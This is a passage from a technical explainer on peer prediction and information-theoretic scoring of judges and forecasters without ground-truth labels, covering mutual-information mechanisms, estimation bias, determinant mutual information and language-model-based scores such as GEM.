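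If two judges are related only through the truth, the peer score is a lower bound on the information that each judge has about the truth. If they share mistakes, the score can exceed that information. The score depends as much on the peer as on the judge, so it doesn't estimate the judge's accuracy. The same judge, who is right 80% of the time, would score only 0.010 bits with a peer who is right 60% of the time, and the full 0.278 bits with a peer who is always right.

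A very different pair of judges can get the same score. A judge who is right 95% of the time and a peer who is right 70% of the time also agree on 68% of the statements, since 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68. Their answers also share 0.096 bits, but the judge's answers carry 0.714 bits about the truth and the peer's only 0.119. Because mutual information is symmetric, both get the same score, and you can't tell from their answers which one is the expert.

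As with recorded labels, a majority answer gives a tighter bound than a single one. Using the majority answer of three independent 80% judges as the peer raises the shared information from 0.096 to 0.170 bits. A scorer comparing several judges should use the same peer or panel for all of them, so that no judge gains or loses from being paired with a better or worse peer.

### Other measures that reward honesty

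Many measures have the required properties. Kong and Schoenebeck construct a whole family by comparing the actual table of answers with the table we would see if the reports were independent:

$$MI_f(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\; f\!\left(\frac{p(a)\,p(b)}{p(a,b)}\right)$$

Here f can be any convex function (one whose graph never curves downwards) with f(1) = 0. Choosing $f(t) = -\log_2 t$ gives Shannon's mutual information. Choosing $f(t) = |t-1|$ gives total-variation information:

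$$MI_{TV}(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} \big|\,p(a,b) - p(a)\,p(b)\,\big|$$

For the two 80% judges, independent reports would put 0.25 in every cell, and each of the four actual cells differs from that by 0.09, for a total of 0.36. Half of this, 0.18, is how often the judges agree on the *same* item (68%) minus how often one judge's answer on one item matches the other's answer on a *different* item (50%). In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed paying judges this difference for yes/no questions on which the judges do no worse than chance. Two judges who always say "yes" agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they get nothing.

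Total-variation information has no logarithm, so a rare pair of answers cannot dominate it, and for yes/no answers it never exceeds 1. But it can ignore differences in confidence. The forecaster from the opening section says 95% on half the items and 65% on the others. When these forecasts are compared with the answers of a peer who is right 80% of the time, Shannon's measure is 0.123 bits. It drops to 0.096 bits if the forecaster rounds everything to "true" or "false". The total-variation score is 0.36 before and after rounding, so it gives the forecaster no reason to report the finer distinction. Shannon's measure does, because −log t is *strictly* convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches.

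Shannon mutual information is also exactly linked to log-loss, and Kong and Schoenebeck extend this link to people who already have some information, Z. If someone predicts B from Z and then learns A, their average log-loss falls by I(A;B|Z), the information A adds about B beyond what Z provides. An organiser can therefore pay for mutual information one item at a time by paying for improvements in a forecast of B.

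The information measures that come from other proper scores, such as the Brier score, protect only against the judge's own alterations. Suppose a judge knows the colour of a playing card and a peer reports its suit. Knowing the colour improves the Brier score for predicting the suit by 0.25, summed over the possible answers. If the peer reports only "red" or "black", the improvement doubles to 0.5, although the peer now gives less information. Shannon's measure is 1 bit in both cases.

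### Scoring and combining forecasts without labels

*Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) extends the method from answers to probabilities. Its running example is predicting whether a startup will succeed from two sources, a description of the company and a survey of amateur investors. Very few of the companies have a known outcome, so there are few labels to train on. If we trained one model on each source and rewarded them for agreeing, both could learn to predict success every time. Kong and Schoenebeck call this the "naive agreement" problem.

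Their solution assumes conditional independence: the two sources are related only through the truth. Let $p_A(t)$ and $p_B(t)$ be the probabilities that two correct forecasts give to the answer t, and p(t) its base rate. Bayes' rule then gives

$$K = \sum_t \frac{p_A(t)\,p_B(t)}{p(t)},$$

where K is how many times more often the two pieces of evidence occur together than they would if they were unrelated. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, whose average is the mutual information between the sources. The formula contains only the forecasts and the base rate, so the scorer never needs to know the outcome.

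Suppose half of all startups succeed, and Alice and Bob are independent forecasters who say 80% or 20% and are well calibrated. If both say 80%, K = (0.64 + 0.04) ÷ 0.5 = 1.36, and each earns $\log_2 1.36$ = 0.444 bits. If one says 80% and the other 20%, K is 0.64 and each loses 0.644 bits. The forecasts match 68% of the time, so each earns 0.096 bits on average, as before. If Alice exaggerates to 100% or 0% while Bob stays honest, the average drops to 0.038 bits.

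With a single startup, however, Alice and Bob could agree in advance to say 100%. K would then be 2, and each would earn a full bit. Honesty is still an equilibrium, in that neither gains by being the only one to lie, but it isn't the best-paid one. With two or more similar startups, the organiser can subtract a penalty for agreement between forecasts of *different* startups:

$$\text{score} = \log_2 K_{\text{same}} - \frac{K_{\text{different}} - 1}{\ln 2}$$

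For honest forecasters, $K_{\text{different}}$ averages exactly 1, so the penalty averages zero and they still score 0.096 bits. If both forecasters always say 100%, they score 1 − 1.443 = −0.443 bits.

Schoenebeck and Yu, in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, use a similar rule for answers that are not probabilities. They use some items to estimate how strongly each pair of answers is related, and pay judges for their answers on the rest. Whatever estimate they use, the expected payment cannot exceed the true mutual information between the reports. A poor estimate may therefore underpay honest judges, but dishonest judges can't expect to earn more than honest judges would under an accurate estimate.

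The same score can train models without labels. In Kong and Schoenebeck's result, its highest possible average is the mutual information between the two sources, and the correct probabilities reach it. The scorer can then combine the two forecasts by multiplying them, dividing by the base rate, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$p(t\,|\,A,B) \;\propto\; \frac{p_A(t)\,p_B(t)}{p(t)}$$

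If half of startups succeed, two independent forecasts of 80% combine to give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If only 10% succeed, the same two forecasts give 99.3%, because each source's evidence must have raised the probability from 10% to 80%. Averaging the forecasts gives 80% in both cases, which discards much of the evidence.

This result concerns the best possible score, with no experiments and no analysis of how much data the training needs. It also assumes that the sources have only the truth in common. If the description and the survey both reflect the sex of the chief executive, the score will reward forecasts based on that. Other forecasts may also reach the same maximum. If two yes/no judges agree 68% of the time, accuracies of 80% and 80% fit the data as well as 95% and 70%, or 68% and 100%. Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee applies only when the data allow one solution, apart from relabelling.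 They expect this when the sources are much more detailed than the answer, as a company description is.

The ordinary log score appears as a special case of a second method in the paper. Suppose the scorer has a model of the peer's mistakes. A forecast about the truth then implies a forecast of the peer's answer, just as it did for the clerk's labels:

$$q(b) = \sum_t p(b\,|\,t)\,p_A(t)$$

If Alice says 80% and the peer makes mistakes 20% of the time, the implied probability that the peer says "yes" is 68%. The scorer takes the log-loss of this probability against the peer's actual answer. The loss is 0.556 bits if the peer agrees and 1.644 if not, which averages to 0.904. Subtracting this from the peer's 1 bit of entropy gives 0.096 again. Choosing the forecasting model and the error model together to minimize this loss is maximum likelihood, the standard method of finding the parameters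 that make the observed data most probable. The scorer has to write down a plausible error model, though, which is easy for yes/no answers and hard for a peer report as complicated as an essay.

### Asking what other people will say

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, needs only one question. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how often other people will give each answer. The serum rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. In the version that Kong and Schoenebeck analyse, the organiser compares each person with a randomly chosen peer:

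$$\text{information score} = \log_2 \frac{\text{actual share of people who gave your answer}}{\text{share that the peer predicted}}$$

A separate log score rewards accurate predictions.

The serum gives a judge who thinks a proof is flawed a reason to say so, even though most peers will probably say "sound". In the earlier example, judges who think the proof is flawed predict that 38% of the others will say so, and those who think it is sound predict 22%. If the proof really is flawed, 80% will say "flawed", far more than either group predicted. If it is sound, only 20% will. Weighing both possibilities, a judge who thinks the proof is flawed expects to score 0.18 bits by saying "flawed" and −0.45 bits by saying "sound".

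Kong and Schoenebeck show that the average information score is also a mutual information, between a person's answer and the overall distribution of opinion, given one peer's answer. For the proofs, it is 0.085 bits.

The theory behind the Bayesian truth serum assumes infinitely many respondents who share the same prior beliefs and whose answers are independent given the overall split of opinion. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method in several studies, mainly with questions about what people recognized. There are fairly few experiments on peer prediction as a whole, and their results are mixed.

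Schoenebeck and Yu's alternative needs only three people, who may differ in their tastes. Alice predicts Chloe's answer, sees Bob's answer, and revises her prediction. Bob's score is the improvement in Alice's log score. Suppose each of the three is independently right 80% of the time, and Alice thinks the statement is true. She first gives a 68% chance that Chloe will say "true". This rises to 76% if Bob says "true" and falls to 50% if he says "false". Bob's average score is 0.049 bits, less than the 0.096 bits of mutual information between his answer and Chloe's, because Alice's own judgment already gave her some of the information in his answer.

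This method has the advantage that it can treat each question separately. Schoenebeck and Yu describe a reviewer who likes a paper on an unpopular topic. If a rule learned how two reviewers' ratings are related from papers on all topics, it would mispredict the other reviewer's rating of this paper, so the first reviewer might gain by misreporting. Alice knows about the topic and can allow for its unpopularity.

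### Markets that resolve themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays people according to what eventually happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose one that pays according to the last forecast instead. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state a probability. After each forecast the market closes with some small probability. If the final forecast gives the answer t a probability r(t), a person who moved the forecast from q′ to q earns

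$$\sum_t r(t)\,\log_2\frac{q(t)}{q'(t)}.$$

Someone who raises the probability from 50% to 80% in a market that ends at 90% earns 0.9 × 0.678 − 0.1 × 1.322 = 0.478 bits. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so a crowd that always gives the same number earns nothing.

The last forecaster is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because they have seen everyone else's evidence. But they have also seen your forecast, so you might gain by misleading them. Exaggeration is especially tempting because matching forecasts score better when both are confident. The remedy is to keep each forecaster at least k people away from the one who determines their pay, and to give the last k people a flat fee. With enough independent evidence in between, an early exaggeration has almost no effect on the final forecast.

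The required gap, k, is longer when people are less informative. If each person has evidence that is right 80% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula gives a k of six. An organiser who also wants about 20 people to receive scores would close the market with probability 1/26 after each forecast, so that 26 people take part on average.

Honesty is an equilibrium here, not a dominant strategy, so it is the best choice only for someone who expects the others to be honest too. The proof also requires that people have independent evidence and the same prior beliefs. Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future work, so it is not yet known how real traders would behave.

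The methods differ a good deal in what they demand from the organiser:

| Method | What the organiser collects | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Information between reports | Answers from two or more judges on many items | Items look alike in advance and appear in random order |
| Forecast pairs | Probabilities from two sources, and the base rate; two or more items to prevent collusion | Sources are related only through the truth |
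| Bayesian truth serum | One answer and one prediction of others' answers from each person | A very large group with the same prior beliefs |
| Three judges | Two answers, and a third person's forecast before and after seeing one of them | Shared prior beliefs, and answers that help to predict each other |
| Self-resolving market | Public forecasts from a long sequence of people | Shared prior beliefs and independent evidence |

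A scorer who already has two judges' yes/no answers and cannot ask for more can use only the rule in the first row. Treating its result as a lower bound on what a judge knows about the truth requires the judges' mistakes to be independent, though honest reporting under the rule does not.

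## Estimating information from a limited number of cases

The scores so far used exact probabilities, but a real scorer has only a table of counts from a limited number of cases. The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. In small samples it is usually too high, because chance associations between predictions and labels are counted as information.

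### Why a useless predictor scores above zero

Suppose somebody judges 50 statements, half of them true, by tossing a coin. The tosses happen to give the right answer for 14 of the 25 true statements and 14 of the 25 false ones (56%), so the plug-in estimate of mutual information is 1 − 0.990 = 0.010 bits. The estimate would be the same if they had been right for only 11 of each kind (44%). Mutual information can't be negative, so good and bad luck both raise the estimate above the true value of zero, and averaging over many such samples doesn't remove the error.

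*Spatial-Molecular Information Analysis Based on Histopathological Geometry* (2026) gives an example from tissue samples. If 18% of cells test positive at every distance from a boundary, a sample might still show, by chance, 15%, 21%, 17% and 20% at four distances. The formula counts those differences as information.

The size of the bias follows from the bias in the plug-in estimate of *entropy*, which is too low on average. For example, two tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to match, giving an estimated entropy of zero, or differ, giving 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore half a bit, while the true entropy is 1 bit. With k possible values and n cases, the estimate is too low by roughly (k − 1)/(2n) nats on average. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.443 bits.

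Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, applies this to the formula I(F;Y) = H(F) + H(Y) − H(F,Y), where H(F,Y) is the entropy of forecast and label together. If there are r possible forecasts and c possible labels, the table has rc cells, so H(F,Y) has the largest shortfall. Subtracting it makes the estimate of mutual information too high by about

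$$\frac{rc-1}{2n}-\frac{r-1}{2n}-\frac{c-1}{2n}=\frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2n}\text{ nats}=\frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2n\ln 2}\text{ bits.}$$

Bâ also connects this bias to a standard statistical test. For a useless predictor, 2n times the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution, whose mean is (r − 1)(c − 1). The same distribution shows how high a useless predictor can score by luck:

| Table of counts | Cases | Average score of a useless predictor | Score that 1 useless predictor in 20 will exceed |
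|---|---|---|---|
| 2 predictions, 2 labels | 50 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| 2 predictions, 2 labels | 500 | 0.0014 | 0.0055 |
| 10 forecast bins, 2 labels | 50 | 0.130 | 0.244 |
| 10 forecast bins, 2 labels | 500 | 0.013 | 0.024 |

With 50 cases and ten bins, a useless forecaster scores 0.130 bits on average, more than the 0.096 bits shared by two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time. The bias also unfairly favors forecasters who use more distinct probabilities. On 50 cases, a forecaster who uses ten gains about 0.115 bits more by chance than one who says only "true" or "false".

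### Subtracting the bias

The usual remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which subtracts the average in the table. It works well when there are many cases per cell, but the formula becomes inaccurate when there are few. For example, if each of the ten bins contains exactly five of the 50 forecasts, the exact average for a useless forecaster is about 0.153 bits, so the correction leaves some bias. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) adds that (r − 1)(c − 1) is the right multiplier if every combination of forecast and label occurs in the data.

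*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows that the correction can fail badly on very sparse tables, where it averaged 3.739 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.169 bits, even though mutual information cannot be negative. The uncorrected estimates varied less between repeated runs on the sparse tables (standard deviation 0.025 bits) than on the well-filled ones (0.148 bits), so a stable score is not evidence that the bias is small.

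In the extreme case, a forecaster never states the same probability twice, so each row of the table contains a single label. No uncertainty seems to remain, and the plug-in estimate equals the entropy of the labels, however bad the forecasts are. *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* (2024) describes this failure for groupings of objects and avoids it by including the information needed to transmit the table itself.

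A scorer who uses counts must therefore bin the forecasts. By the data-processing inequality, binning cannot add information, so the true information in the binned forecasts is a lower bound on that in the originals. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) builds on this idea. It allows more bins as the data grow but requires the scorer to choose them before seeing any data. Choosing bins to make the score look good would bring the bias back. Paninski also warns that when data are sparse, corrected estimates probably remain biased and the usual confidence intervals are far too narrow.

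### Shuffling the labels

The shuffled-label test estimates the bias without a formula. The scorer keeps the forecasts in place, shuffles the labels among the cases, and recalculates the score. Shuffling removes any real connection between forecasts and labels but preserves the number of cases and how often each forecast and label occurs. Repeating the shuffle many times shows what scores chance alone produces.

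Suppose two judges give verdicts on 50 statements. Each says "true" 25 times, and they agree on 34 statements, or 68%. The plug-in estimate of their mutual information is 0.096 bits. Randomly shuffling one judge's verdicts gives an average estimate of 0.015 bits, and about 2.3% of shuffles give at least 0.096. The judges therefore probably share some information, and subtracting the shuffled average gives an estimate of 0.081 bits.

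*Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of brain cells, shuffled the data 100 times for each cell. It subtracted the average shuffled score from the real score, and counted the information as significant only if the real score exceeded all 100 shuffled scores. A scorer who tests many forecasters needs a threshold this strict, because some forecasters with no skill will score well by luck.

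Subtracting the shuffled average can remove too much if the forecasts are good. Suppose a forecaster puts 50 forecasts into ten bins and every bin contains only one kind of label. Chance has barely raised this score, but shuffling mixes the labels within each bin and produces a bias of about 0.15 bits. Subtracting that bias makes a nearly correct score too low. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* explains that this happens because shuffling spreads the outcomes over more cells, which makes the conditional entropy harder to estimate. According to *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, the correction is more accurate when the true information is low, which is also when it matters most.

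Another method, quadratic extrapolation, calculates the score on smaller and smaller parts of the data and fits a curve to predict its value with unlimited data. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* compared this method with shuffling in simulations of several variables. With enough data, extrapolation still mostly overestimated the score and shuffling mostly underestimated it, so calculating both gives a rough range.

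### Resampling by item or by judge

Shuffling tests whether the information could be zero, but it does not show how precise the score is. A scorer can estimate the precision by resampling, which means drawing 50 items at random from the 50, allowing repeats, recalculating the score, and doing this many times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. For the two judges who agree on 34 of 50 statements, the standard error is about 0.07 bits, nearly as large as the score.

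The spread of the resampled scores is more useful than their average. A resample repeats some items and omits others, which makes its table more irregular than the original and adds the plug-in bias a second time. The scorer should correct each resampled score in the same way as the original score.

If several judges assess the same items, their answers are not independent cases. Suppose ten judges each assess the same 50 proofs, giving 500 answers. Some proofs are hard for everyone, so the judges' errors on the same proof are correlated. If that correlation is 0.3, the 500 answers estimate average accuracy only about as precisely as 500 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 135 independent answers. Resampling single answers would ignore this correlation and make the standard error too small, so the scorer should resample whole proofs, keeping all ten answers on each.

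What to resample depends on the question. Resampling whole items shows how much the score might change with new items and the same judges. Resampling whole judges shows how it might change with new judges, and a claim about both requires resampling both. When comparing two forecasters, it is best to score them on the same resampled items and look at the difference, because a hard set of items lowers both scores.

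### Measuring log-loss on new cases

For forecasts stated as probabilities, testing on separate data is safer than filling in a table. The scorer fits a recalibration rule, such as temperature scaling, on one part of the items and measures the log-loss of the recalibrated forecasts on a second part:

$$\text{held-out score} = H(Y) - \text{average log-loss on the second part.}$$

By the identity in the section on log-loss, the expected loss of any fixed rule is H(Y|F) plus the miscalibration that remains. Hence

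$$E[\text{held-out score}] = I(F;Y) - \text{remaining miscalibration} \;\le\; I(F;Y).$$

The scorer fitted the rule without the cases in the second part, so the rule can't have adapted to chance patterns in them. If H(Y) is known, the held-out score is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information in expectation, however poor the rule is.

If the coin is right on 56% of the first part, the rule converts its answers to probabilities of 56%. On new items the coin is right half the time, so its expected loss is 1.0105 bits and its expected score is −0.0105 bits. The same lucky result gave a plug-in estimate of 0.010 bits, about as far above zero as the expected score is below it. A forecaster whose true accuracy is 80% but who was right on only 76% of the first part would be assigned probabilities of 76%, and would have an expected score of 0.271 bits instead of 0.278.

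The bound applies to the average over many samples, so a single held-out score can still be too high by luck. As the table of label errors showed, measuring the 80% forecaster's log-loss with a standard error of 0.05 bits takes about 260 clean labels. To make better use of the data, a scorer can divide the items into five parts, fit the rule on four and test it on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been tested once, and average the results.

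The entropy of the labels is known if the scorer chose how many would be "yes". Otherwise the scorer has to estimate it. *Embedding optimization reveals long-lasting history dependence in neural spiking activity* notes that the plug-in estimate of entropy always has a downward bias. Using it here lowers the held-out score further, so the score is still a lower bound. The alternative, fitting base rates on the first part and measuring their log-loss on the second, tends to overstate the entropy, so the difference between the two losses can be too high.

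Held-out scores measure the information that a chosen class of rules can use. This usable information is the class's lowest expected loss without the forecasts minus its lowest expected loss with them. Suppose a forecaster is wrong 80% of the time but states 80% confidence. Temperature scaling with a positive power can make those probabilities more or less extreme, but it can't move them across 50%. The lowest expected loss comes from bringing them close to 50%, so the usable information is zero, whereas it is 0.278 bits if the rule can also swap the answers.

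Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when someone only transforms the existing answers. If the forecaster corrects the swap, usable information under temperature scaling rises from 0 to 0.278 bits. A report should therefore state the kind of rule along with the score. A flexible rule can capture more patterns but needs more data to fit, so with a hundred cases a rule with one or two parameters will often score higher on held-out cases.

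### Two limits on any estimator

No method of estimating Shannon's mutual information from a fixed number of cases can be free of bias for every possible table, as Kong (2026) explains in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*. The probability of any particular sequence of d cases is a product of d cell probabilities, so the average of any score calculated from d cases is a polynomial of degree at most d in those probabilities. Shannon's mutual information contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so no such average can equal it for every table.

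The second limit applies to guaranteed lower bounds on mutual information. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) consider any method that computes a lower bound from N cases and is right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that, with a probability of at least 96%, the bound is no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats. This ceiling is 27 bits for a thousand cases and 47 bits for a million, and it rises by only 2 bits when the sample doubles.

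The proof uses a second distribution that looks the same as the original in a sample but contains much less information. It keeps the most common outcomes and replaces all the rare ones with a limited set of equally likely outcomes. If this set is much larger than N², a sample of N will probably not contain any of them twice, just as a small group of people probably has no shared birthday. We then can't tell from the repeats in the sample whether there are millions of rare outcomes or a practically unlimited number. A bound that is valid for every distribution must therefore be low enough to hold for the one with the smaller set.

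This limit matters for long texts, where the information might be hundreds of bits, but not for yes/no labels, which carry at most 1 bit. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating H(Y) and H(Y|F) separately by log-loss and subtracting. Because both estimates tend to be too high, the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it gave realistic values in their experiments. The held-out score avoids this uncertainty only if H(Y) is known, and treating it as known is an assumption about the distribution.

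*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) extends the theorem to a wider family of measures that includes total-variation information. The paper defines total-variation information as half the sum given in the previous section, so it runs from 0 to 1. With 100 cases and a 5% allowance for failure in the proof, no method can reliably certify more than about 18.6 bits of Shannon information, or more than 0.9999975 for total variation, which is almost the entire scale. The theorem does not guarantee that a method will get near these limits.

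They also give a practical way to estimate total variation. A critic, which can be any fixed rule or program, classifies pairs of answers as real (both about the same item) or shuffled. The share of real pairs it identifies plus the share of shuffled pairs it identifies, minus 1, is in expectation a lower bound on the total variation. For two independent 80% judges, a critic that labels a pair real whenever the answers match gives the exact value, 0.18. With a thousand independent pairs of each kind, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, and this error does not depend on how many different answers are possible.

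### Determinant mutual information

Some measures do have an unbiased estimate from a fixed number of cases. Kong proposed one in earlier work, determinant mutual information (DMI). For two judges who answer "yes" or "no", it is

$$\text{DMI}=16\,\big(p_{yy}\,p_{nn}-p_{yn}\,p_{ny}\big)^2,$$

where $p_{yn}$ is the probability that the first judge says "yes" and the second says "no". The difference in brackets is zero if the answers are independent. The factor of 16 makes the measure equal 1 when the judges always agree and each answer is equally common. For two 80% judges, it is 16 × (0.34² − 0.16²)² = 0.130. Like Shannon's measure, it can't rise when a judge garbles honest answers, but it is not in bits and has no exact link to log-loss.

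Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, worked out the best unbiased estimate. With four items, the score is:

- 8/3 if the judges both say "yes" twice and both say "no" twice, or if they disagree on all four items, twice in each direction
- −4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs once
- 0 in every other case.

Judges who always say "yes" get zero. For the two 80% judges, the probabilities of the three cases are 8.4%, 7.1% and 84.5%, so the average score is exactly 0.130. But the standard deviation is 0.84, so an unbiased score from four items is almost useless as a measurement. It makes more sense as a payment that is fair over many rounds.

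With more items, the scorer can use the counts directly. If a and d are the numbers of items on which both say "yes" and both say "no", and b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, the estimate from k items is

$$\frac{16\,\big[a(a-1)d(d-1)+b(b-1)c(c-1)-2abcd\big]}{k(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)}.$$

For the judges who agreed on 34 of 50 statements, a = d = 17 and b = c = 8. The estimate is 0.116, whereas putting the frequencies directly into the definition gives 0.130.

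In August 2026, Aznag and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number of items needed to estimate an information measure without bias. They require only that the measure is zero for independent answers and that neither judge can raise it by garbling their answers. With three or fewer items, only the measure that is always zero has an unbiased estimate. With four or five items and yes/no answers, the only others are DMI and its multiples.

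The proof uses Kong's point about polynomials. Any qualifying polynomial for yes/no answers must contain the squared difference in the definition of DMI as a factor. That factor multiplies four probabilities, so three items are too few. A fifth item allows one more factor, but it must treat all answers alike, and since the probabilities add up to 1, it can only be a constant. Six items allow alternatives, including one that multiplies DMI by a number that grows when either judge gives one answer more often than the other.

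Questions with more than two possible answers are harder. Kong's 2026 paper shows that if both judges choose from n answers, an unbiased measure needs at least 2n items. If one judge gives one to five stars and the other answers only "yes" or "no", no fixed number of items can produce a useful score for the judge with five options.

DMI can also miss real dependence when there are three or more answers. In one of Kong's examples, two judges give each of three answers equally often. Out of every 18 items, they both choose the first answer on 3, both choose the second on 3, and split between the first and second on only 2. Whether one judge chooses the third answer is unrelated to what the other chooses. The judges share 0.084 bits of Shannon information, but their DMI is zero. For such questions, Shannon's measure is usually the better choice despite its bias.

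### Rerunning the same judge

Aznag and colleagues also prove that no information measure based on a proper score, including Shannon's, has an unbiased estimate from a fixed number of items. An unbiased estimate can be possible when the number of items is random. For the Brier score, they give a method that needs at most three items on average.

Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, uses a random number of runs to estimate Shannon information with a single judge. The judge must be something that can repeat a task without remembering it, such as an AI model that chooses its words partly at random. The scorer picks a task, records the judge's answer, and then counts two waiting times:

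- how many reruns on the *same* task it takes to get that answer again, s
- how many runs on *new* random tasks it takes to get that answer, m.

The score in nats is

$$\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{m-1}\right)-\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{s-1}\right),$$

where a sum is zero if its waiting time is 1. If the answer comes back on the second rerun but takes four new tasks to appear, the score is 1.833 − 1 = 0.833 nats, or 1.20 bits. An answer that is common on this task and rare on others gets a high score.

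If each run matches with probability p, the wait lasts more than j runs with probability (1 − p)^j, so the term 1/j in the sum contributes (1 − p)^j / j to the average. Adding these contributions for every j gives exactly −ln p. The average score is therefore the logarithm of how much more likely the answer is on this task than on a random one. This is the pointwise mutual information between the task and the answer, so averaging the scores over tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the mutual information.

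For m possible answers, the method needs at most 1 + 2m runs per round on average, or five for a yes/no question, though a single round can take many more. The score is also noisy. For a judge who is right 80% of the time, with fresh random errors on each run, its standard deviation is about 1.6 bits, so reducing the standard error to 0.05 bits takes about 1,060 rounds, or 5,300 runs. That is feasible for a program that takes little compute but not for a person, who would also remember the earlier answers.

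Robertson stresses that the information two reruns share is different from the information each carries about the task. In Robertson's example, the task is to report a random bit, and the runs make mistakes independently. If 20% of the answers are wrong, two runs share 0.096 bits, while each carries 0.278 bits about the task, which is the amount the waiting times recover.

In that example, the task contains only the true answer. Real tasks also have a topic, a length and a style, and information about any of these counts towards the score. Suppose a judge says "true" whenever a statement has an even number of words, and half the statements do. The judge scores a full bit, because it always repeats its answer when rerun on the same statement but gives that answer for only half of new statements. Swapping "true" and "false" in a judge's answers also leaves the score unchanged.

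Consistent mistakes have a similar effect. If the 80% judge gets the same 20% of statements wrong on every run, and says "true" half the time, its score rises from 0.278 bits to 1 bit though it is no more accurate. The task determines the truth, so the judge's answers can't contain more information about the truth than about the task. Robertson's score is therefore an upper limit on how much information the answers contain about the truth. The information they share with the answers of a peer whose errors are independent is a lower limit. For this judge and an equally accurate peer, the upper limit is 1 bit, the lower limit is 0.096 bits, and the actual amount is 0.278 bits.

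## Scoring written answers with a language model

Two reviewers who both recommend rejecting a paper will almost never write the same review. A table of counts for reviews, summaries or explanations would therefore have a separate row and column for nearly every text, which makes the plug-in estimate useless.

A scorer could sort the texts into a few categories, such as "accept" and "reject", and count those instead, but sorting can lose information. Robertson shows that sorting keeps all the information about the task only if all the texts in a category support the same beliefs about the task. Reviews that differ only in wording meet this condition, but rejections for different reasons usually don't. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, point out that editors often rely more on a review's arguments than on its ratings.

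They solve this by getting the probabilities from a language model. It predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can give a probability to any text, including text that nobody has written before.

### From token probabilities to bits

Lu and colleagues call their method the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM). It shows the model one person's review of a paper and rewards that person according to how well the model then predicts someone else's review of the same paper. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this into a measure of information by subtracting how well the model predicts the second review without seeing the first. They call the result GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. For a candidate text a and a reference text b, it works as follows:

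1. A language model rewrites both texts as summaries in a standard style, so that a shared way of writing doesn't count as shared information.
2. A second model, the evaluation model, reads the candidate and gives a probability to each token of the reference, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives q(b|a).
3. The evaluation model does the same without the candidate, which gives q(b).
4. The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

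$$\text{GEM}(a,b) = \log_2 q(b\,|\,a) - \log_2 q(b)$$

If the model's probabilities are correct, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the written answer and the reference. The reference can be an ordinary peer report and need not be a perfect answer.

In this made-up example, the reference is "The baselines are weak", and the candidate review criticizes the paper for comparing its method only with outdated ones. Each word counts as one token.

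| Word in the reference | Probability without the candidate | Probability with the candidate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 20% | 20% | 0 bits |
| baselines | 1% | 8% | 3 bits |
| are | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| weak | 5% | 20% | 2 bits |
| **Whole sentence** | 0.005% | 0.16% | 5 bits |

The candidate makes the sentence 32 times more likely, so it scores 5 bits. A vague review that could fit any paper would barely change the probabilities, so it would score close to zero.

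Three of the 5 bits come from mentioning the right topic. A candidate that praised the baselines would also raise the probability of "baselines" to 8%, but it would lower that of "weak" to 1.25%. It would gain 3 bits and lose 2, so it would score 1 bit despite giving the opposite verdict.

GEM-S, a variant based on an idea from Lu and colleagues, reduces this problem by giving the evaluation model a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, both times. If the abstract alone raises the probability of "baselines" to 4%, mentioning the topic adds only 1 bit. The critical candidate then scores 3 bits and the one who praised the baselines scores −1.

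### Testing GEM on peer reviews

Xu and colleagues first compared GEM with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of classmates' project proposals. The rank correlation was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.54, when they simply asked it to grade the reviews.

Their second test used human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They replaced one human review of each paper with a review written by a language model from the abstract alone. The average GEM-S score fell by 0.57 standard deviations, but GPT-4o's average grade rose by 0.72. GPT-4o also gave slightly higher grades to human reviews after rewording or padding, whereas GEM and GEM-S did not.

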